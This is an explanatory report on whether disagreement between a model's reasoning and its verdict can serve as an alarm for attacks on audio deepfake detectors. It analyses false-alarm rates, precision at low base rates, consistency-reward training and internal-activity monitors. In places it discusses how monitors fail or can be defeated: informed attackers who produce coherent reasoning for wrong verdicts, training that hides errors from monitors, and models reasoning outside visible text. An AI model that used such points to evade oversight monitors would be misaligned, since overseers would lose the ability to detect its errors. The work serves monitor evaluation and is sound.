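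Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could affect that accuracy. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A generated rationale could be part of that information, but the Act doesn't require one. A fluent but unreliable rationale could make the output harder to interpret correctly.

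Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to disregard or override its output, and the system's design must help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The experiments on wrong explanations suggest that a rationale can strengthen this tendency.

Article 86 gives some people affected by a decision the right to have the organisation that made it explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A police force couldn't meet this duty just by handing over the detector's trace, because the trace doesn't show how much weight officers gave the verdict or what other evidence they considered.

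Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model fail. An alarm based on reasoning traces could be one such measure, but its developer would need to show how many attacks it catches and how often it goes off on ordinary recordings.

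## False alarms, and what they mean for using reasoning as a monitor

An alarm could flag every case in which a model's reasons contradict its verdict. But such contradictions also occur when nobody has attacked the model, and each of those would be a false alarm. The alarm's value therefore depends on how common they are in ordinary use.

### How often reasons and answers disagree without an attack

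The measured rate depends partly on what researchers count as a disagreement. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) gave six language models questions on history, politics and general knowledge in six languages. They removed the final answer from each trace and had Llama-4-Scout, one of the six models, choose the option that the remaining text supported. They counted a trace as inconsistent if Llama-4-Scout chose a different option or labeled the text inconclusive.

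Two other studies examined models trained to answer questions about images or video, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to extract the conclusion from each trace and compare it with the final answer. They also counted a trace as inconsistent if it had no clear conclusion. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini whether each answer was consistent with its trace. Human experts repeated the check on 50 responses from each of two benchmarks.

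Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, used the broadest definition. Claude Opus 4.6 scanned AI safety tests for traces that reach a different conclusion from the answer, argue both ways, make no sense, raise points the answer ignores, don't address the question, or contain too little reasoning to have produced the answer.

| Material | Models | Disagreement without an attack |
|---|---|---|
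| Safety test on moral uncertainty | Three | 0.9% to 10.0% |
| Safety tests on a model's awareness of its own situation | Three | 2.0% to 26.0% |
| Image questions, after reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1% to 16.3% |
| Video and mathematics questions, after reinforcement learning | Another version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.7% to 20.3% |
| Knowledge questions in English | Six | 0.9% to 3.1% |
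| Knowledge questions in Korean | Six | 8.5% to 13.3% |
| Unaltered audio from the acoustic tests in *SARA* | Five | 7.0% to 29.4% |

The audio figures are shares of individual comments, with six comments per recording. The others are shares of whole responses.

Santano also reports a rate of 0.0% on a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents. But that test had only one sample, so the figure is almost meaningless.

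The 26.0% comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions about which stage of a model's development a text came from. Most of those flags were for thin reasoning. Google's service returns only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, which may be why it looked thin. Most of DeepSeek V4 Pro's flags on two of the other tests were for missing reasoning, and in one printed example the reasoning field is empty. An alarm that responded only to outright contradictions would go off less often on these tests.

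Some of the measured disagreement comes from the judges. Llama-4-Scout matched the human consensus on the implied answer in only 15 of 24 traces. Ovalle and colleagues machine-translated the Korean traces into English before judging them, which may have introduced errors. In *SARA*, the model that reads the comments had an F1 score of about 95%. If it misreads one comment in 20, reading errors could account for nearly half of the contradictions it found in Phi-4's comments on unaltered audio. An analyst who has to check the recording loses the same amount of time whether the contradiction is real or a reading error.

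### Which to believe when they disagree

Cao and colleagues studied responses in which a model's reasoning pointed to one answer but the model gave another. The final answer was right more often than the one the reasoning implied, so trusting the reasoning over the final answer was usually a mistake.

In one example from Cao and colleagues, a model has to decide whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera. It reasons that the trailer looks larger and must be closer, then correctly answers "traffic cone". Cao and colleagues attribute such cases to training that rewards only the final answer. A model can learn a shortcut to the right answer and write reasoning that doesn't match the shortcut.

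On PuzzleVQA, a set of visual pattern puzzles, 12.9% of one model's responses were inconsistent but correct, and 3.6% were inconsistent and wrong. Inconsistency was therefore not a sign of error on this test, since about 78% of the inconsistent responses were correct, compared with 75% of the consistent ones.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, nearly all of the same model's inconsistent answers were wrong. (The breakdown for that benchmark implies that 61% of responses were inconsistent, while the paper's main results give 15.8%, so it may include responses with no readable answer.)

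Huang and colleagues found the opposite balance in the model Video-R1-7B. On a benchmark of questions about videos, 18.4% of its responses had correct reasoning but a wrong answer and only 2.5% had the reverse, so a reader would have done better here to trust the reasoning than the answer.

Mixed-up option letters may be part of the explanation. Huang and colleagues gave a related model its own earlier reasoning and the same options in a new order. On the same benchmark, it repeated its answer only 49.8% of the time. Many traces end with a letter, such as "the answer is (C)", which points to the wrong option once the order changes. A model that relies on the letter can therefore reason correctly and still choose the wrong option. This problem wouldn't affect an audio detector that writes "fake" or "real" instead of a letter.

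In the multilingual study, a disagreement between the trace and the answer was a useful but weak sign of an error. Llama-3.3-70B's English traces were inconsistent with only 10.6% of its wrong answers, so checking for inconsistency would miss most errors. The traces were also inconsistent with 1.8% of its right answers, and because the model was right 89% of the time, these false alarms outnumbered the errors caught. An answer with an inconsistent trace had about a 43% chance of being wrong, compared with 11% for all answers.

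The figures for Phi-4 in *SARA* suggest that when a comment contradicts the verdict, the verdict is usually right on unaltered audio but usually wrong under acoustic attack. On unaltered audio, 88.8% of Phi-4's verdicts were correct. Comments contradicted the verdict 11.4% of the time overall and 16.7% of the time when the verdict was wrong. If these figures cover the same recordings, about 84% of the contradicting comments accompanied correct verdicts. A similar calculation for acoustic attacks suggests that 60% to 77% of them accompanied wrong verdicts, depending on how many of Phi-4's original errors remained. This calculation assumes that the attack success rate covers only recordings that Phi-4 had originally labelled correctly. A reader would therefore need to know whether the audio had been attacked before deciding whether to trust the comments over the verdict.

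### What Phi-4's alarm would find

Phi-4 had the largest increase under acoustic attack in comments that contradicted a wrong verdict. Across all its verdicts, right and wrong, the share of comments that contradicted the verdict rose from 11.4% to 24.5%.

Suppose that an alarm goes off for 11.4% of ordinary recordings and 24.5% of attacked ones. This is a simplification, because the published rates describe comments and each recording has six. If b is the base rate of attacks, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then:

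Precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The table applies this to 10,000 recordings.

| | 1% attacked | 50% attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked recordings | 100 | 5,000 |
| True alarms | 25 | 1,225 |
| False alarms | 1,129 | 570 |
| Missed attacks | 75 | 3,775 |
| Precision | 2.1% | 68.2% |

The same alarm seems to work fairly well in a balanced test but looks nearly useless when attacks are rare. It still helps somewhat when 1% of recordings are attacks, because an analyst would find one attack for every 47 flagged recordings, compared with one in 100 chosen at random. But the alarm would miss three-quarters of the attacks.

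Phi-4 did slightly worse on the second synthetic dataset, where the share of contradicting comments rose from 8.3% without an attack to 13.9% with one. If 1% of recordings were attacked, precision would be 1.7%, meaning that 1.7% of the recordings flagged by a contradicting comment would have been attacked.

The trained classifier in *SARA* would also raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. Assuming half of its test samples were attacked, its published precision would fall to about 2.6% for acoustic attacks and 4.5% for linguistic ones if only 1% of samples were attacked.

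### What a stricter threshold would have to achieve

An operator could require stronger evidence before the alarm goes off. If 1% of recordings are attacked, half of the alarms will be correct only if an attacked recording is 99 times as likely as an ordinary one to set off the alarm. For Phi-4, it is about 2.1 times as likely.

The next table shows how many false alarms the operator could allow among the 9,900 ordinary recordings if the alarm still caught about 25 attacks.

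| Target precision | False alarms allowed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 221 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 25 | 0.25% |
| 90% | 3 | 0.03% |

To reach 50%, the stricter threshold would have to remove about 98% of the false alarms without losing any true alarms. To confirm that it had, researchers would need to test about 1,200 ordinary recordings, even if none of them set off a false alarm, to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 0.25%.

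One obvious threshold is the number of comments that contradict the verdict. Suppose that each of Phi-4's six comments contradicts the verdict independently, at the published rates. With 100 attacked recordings out of 10,000, the results would be:

| Contradicting comments required | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 81 | 5,111 | 1.6% |
| At least 2 | 45 | 1,414 | 3.1% |
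| At least 3 | 16 | 225 | 6.7% |
| At least 4 | 3 or 4 | 21 | 14.5% |

Precision improves, but only because the alarm gives up on almost every attack.

Real comments are unlikely to be independent, since a model that calls the pitch robotic will probably call the style robotic too. If all six comments always agreed, as in the simplified calculation above, requiring more of them would leave the rates at 24.5% and 11.4%.

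A strict threshold could still separate attacked recordings from ordinary ones well if all six comments contradicted the verdict in attacked recordings and only an occasional comment did in ordinary ones. We can't tell from the averages whether this happened, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many comments contradicted the verdict in each recording.

### Acting on a contradiction

At these rates, a person should review any recording where the reasoning contradicts the verdict. Software should not reverse the verdict automatically. In the example with 1% attacked, reversing all 1,153 flagged verdicts would correct about 200 errors and introduce about 950.

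A coherent trace should never be used to rule out an attack. In that example, the chance of an attack falls only from 1% to 0.85% when the alarm doesn't go off. It would fall even less for an attack like the one on Gemma's American female voice, where nearly every comment supported the wrong label. Santano describes consistency as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a trace, since a model can write consistent reasons after settling on its answer.

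A weak alarm becomes more useful when combined with other evidence. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by r/f, which is about 2.1 for Phi-4. Suppose a second check goes off 20 times as often for attacked recordings as for ordinary ones. An alarm from that check alone would raise the chance of an attack from 1% to about 17%, and a contradiction in the trace as well would raise it to about 30%.

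This multiplication works only if the two signals are independent once we know whether there was an attack. The model's confidence in its verdict may not be independent of the trace, because an uncertain model is likely to write mixed comments and also give a low confidence score. Confidence is easy to record and worth using, but it may flag mostly the same recordings as the trace. A provenance check, or a detector with a different design, is more likely to add new information.

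The alarm also needs a separate threshold for each model and each source of material. In *SARA*'s acoustic tests, 7% of Audio Flamingo 3's comments on unaltered recordings contradicted the verdict. In the linguistic tests, the figure for unaltered synthetic voices was 28% to 34%. An operator who planned for 7% would get at least four times as many false alarms as expected on the synthetic voices.

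In the scan of safety tests, Gemini's rate ranged from 1.0% to 26.0% across tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had its highest rate (10.0%) on the moral questions, where Gemini had its lowest. A model's general reputation for consistency therefore can't replace measuring it on the recordings it will receive. An operator should repeat the measurement whenever the model or its instructions change.

### Training that removes the warning

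A developer might try to prevent false alarms by training the model to keep its reasons and answers in agreement. Training that rewards only correct answers seems to make them disagree more often. In Huang and colleagues' work, it raised disagreement from 17.7% to 20.3% on the video questions and from 14.8% to 18.7% on the mathematics questions. Disagreement also rose in the human checks, but by only two or three responses out of 50. In *AutoRubric*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that inconsistency increased during this kind of training.

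Cao and colleagues therefore added a reward for consistency. They used GPT-5's judgements to train a small classifier, which scored how well each trace supported its answer. On the pattern puzzles, disagreement fell from 16.3% to 3.4%, while accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.6%.

False alarms became much rarer after the change, but errors also became harder for a monitor to detect. The share of the model's wrong answers that came with an inconsistent trace fell from about 15% to 4%, so nearly all the remaining errors had reasoning that supported them.

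Stronger pressure for consistency could also make the answers worse. When the researchers added the consistency reward directly to the reward for correct answers, disagreement on the puzzles fell to 0.55%, but accuracy dropped to 75.3%, lower than with no consistency reward.

In another test, on questions about spatial relations, they replaced their classifier with GPT-4o-mini. Disagreement fell, but the share of responses that were consistent and wrong rose from 19.0% to 22.1%.

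Huang and colleagues reward a model for giving the same correct answer after they shuffle the options, and give it a smaller reward for repeating the same wrong answer. The method improved accuracy on the video benchmark from 64.3% to 65.6%, so it may be reasonable for someone who cares only about answers. But it also rewards consistent errors, which a contradiction alarm can't detect.

A developer can instead reward the content of the reasoning. Jia and colleagues collected eight solutions to each problem from the model, identified the steps that recurred in the correct ones, and rewarded new traces for including those steps. Compared with training on answers alone, this reduced the share of responses with a correct answer but reasoning that conflicted with it from 6.7% to 2.0%, and raised accuracy from 53.8% to 55.3%.

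A similar reward could train an audio detector to make comments that match measured features of the recording, such as pause length. A contradiction would then more likely mean that the model had detected something real. This is untested, and the recurring steps could still be habits that happen to accompany correct answers.

### Monitors that read internal activity

Some monitors examine the activity inside the model instead of its written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic is working on them because models may do more of their thinking outside the text as they become more capable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

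Audio detection already has this problem to some extent, since some detectors do almost perfectly on unaltered recordings without writing anything.

Lindsey also says the alternative has limits. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, so Anthropic's team now concentrates on research that could help safety work within about 18 months. Anthropic already uses monitors in production that are based on tools for translating internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

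The low base rate of attacks limits these monitors too. Gavin_Lee's monitor for the audio detector AASIST caught about 61% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5% on harmlessly altered clips. If 1% of recordings were attacked, its precision would be about 11%. That is five times the precision of Phi-4's contradictions, but the two aren't directly comparable because the attacks were of different kinds. An attacker who knew about the monitor could also defeat it.

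Internal monitors have practical drawbacks as well. They require access to the model's internal activity, which companies selling closed models usually don't give customers. They also typically produce a score, which a forensic analyst can't check against the recording the way they can check a remark about missing breaths. A consistency check needs only the stored text, so an investigator can run it long after the event.

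The two methods could work together. An internal monitor could select recordings for review, and the trace could suggest where the reviewer should listen.

### What an evaluation should report

A study that proposes reasoning traces as an alarm should let readers repeat the precision calculation with their own base rate. It should report:

- How often the reasons contradict the verdict in ordinary errors, and how many errors that figure covers.
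- The false-alarm rate per recording when nobody has attacked. The test should include background noise, compression and telephone audio. Researchers should also publish the number of contradicting comments in each recording and the error rate of the model that reads them.
- The class balance, meaning the share of samples that somebody attacked. The proportions of real and fake voices should be the same in the attacked and unattacked groups, or the verdict alone may reveal the attack. Researchers should also give the precision at a realistic base rate, such as 1%.
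- The performance, on the same recordings, of a baseline that uses only the verdict and the model's confidence.
- How well the alarm transfers to other models, datasets and languages when the threshold stays fixed. The classifier in *SARA* did much worse on a second source of traces.
- The result of a test with an informed attacker, who knows how the alarm works and tries to produce a wrong verdict with coherent reasons and ordinary confidence. This test should measure how often the attacker succeeds at both at once, and how much harder the attack becomes.
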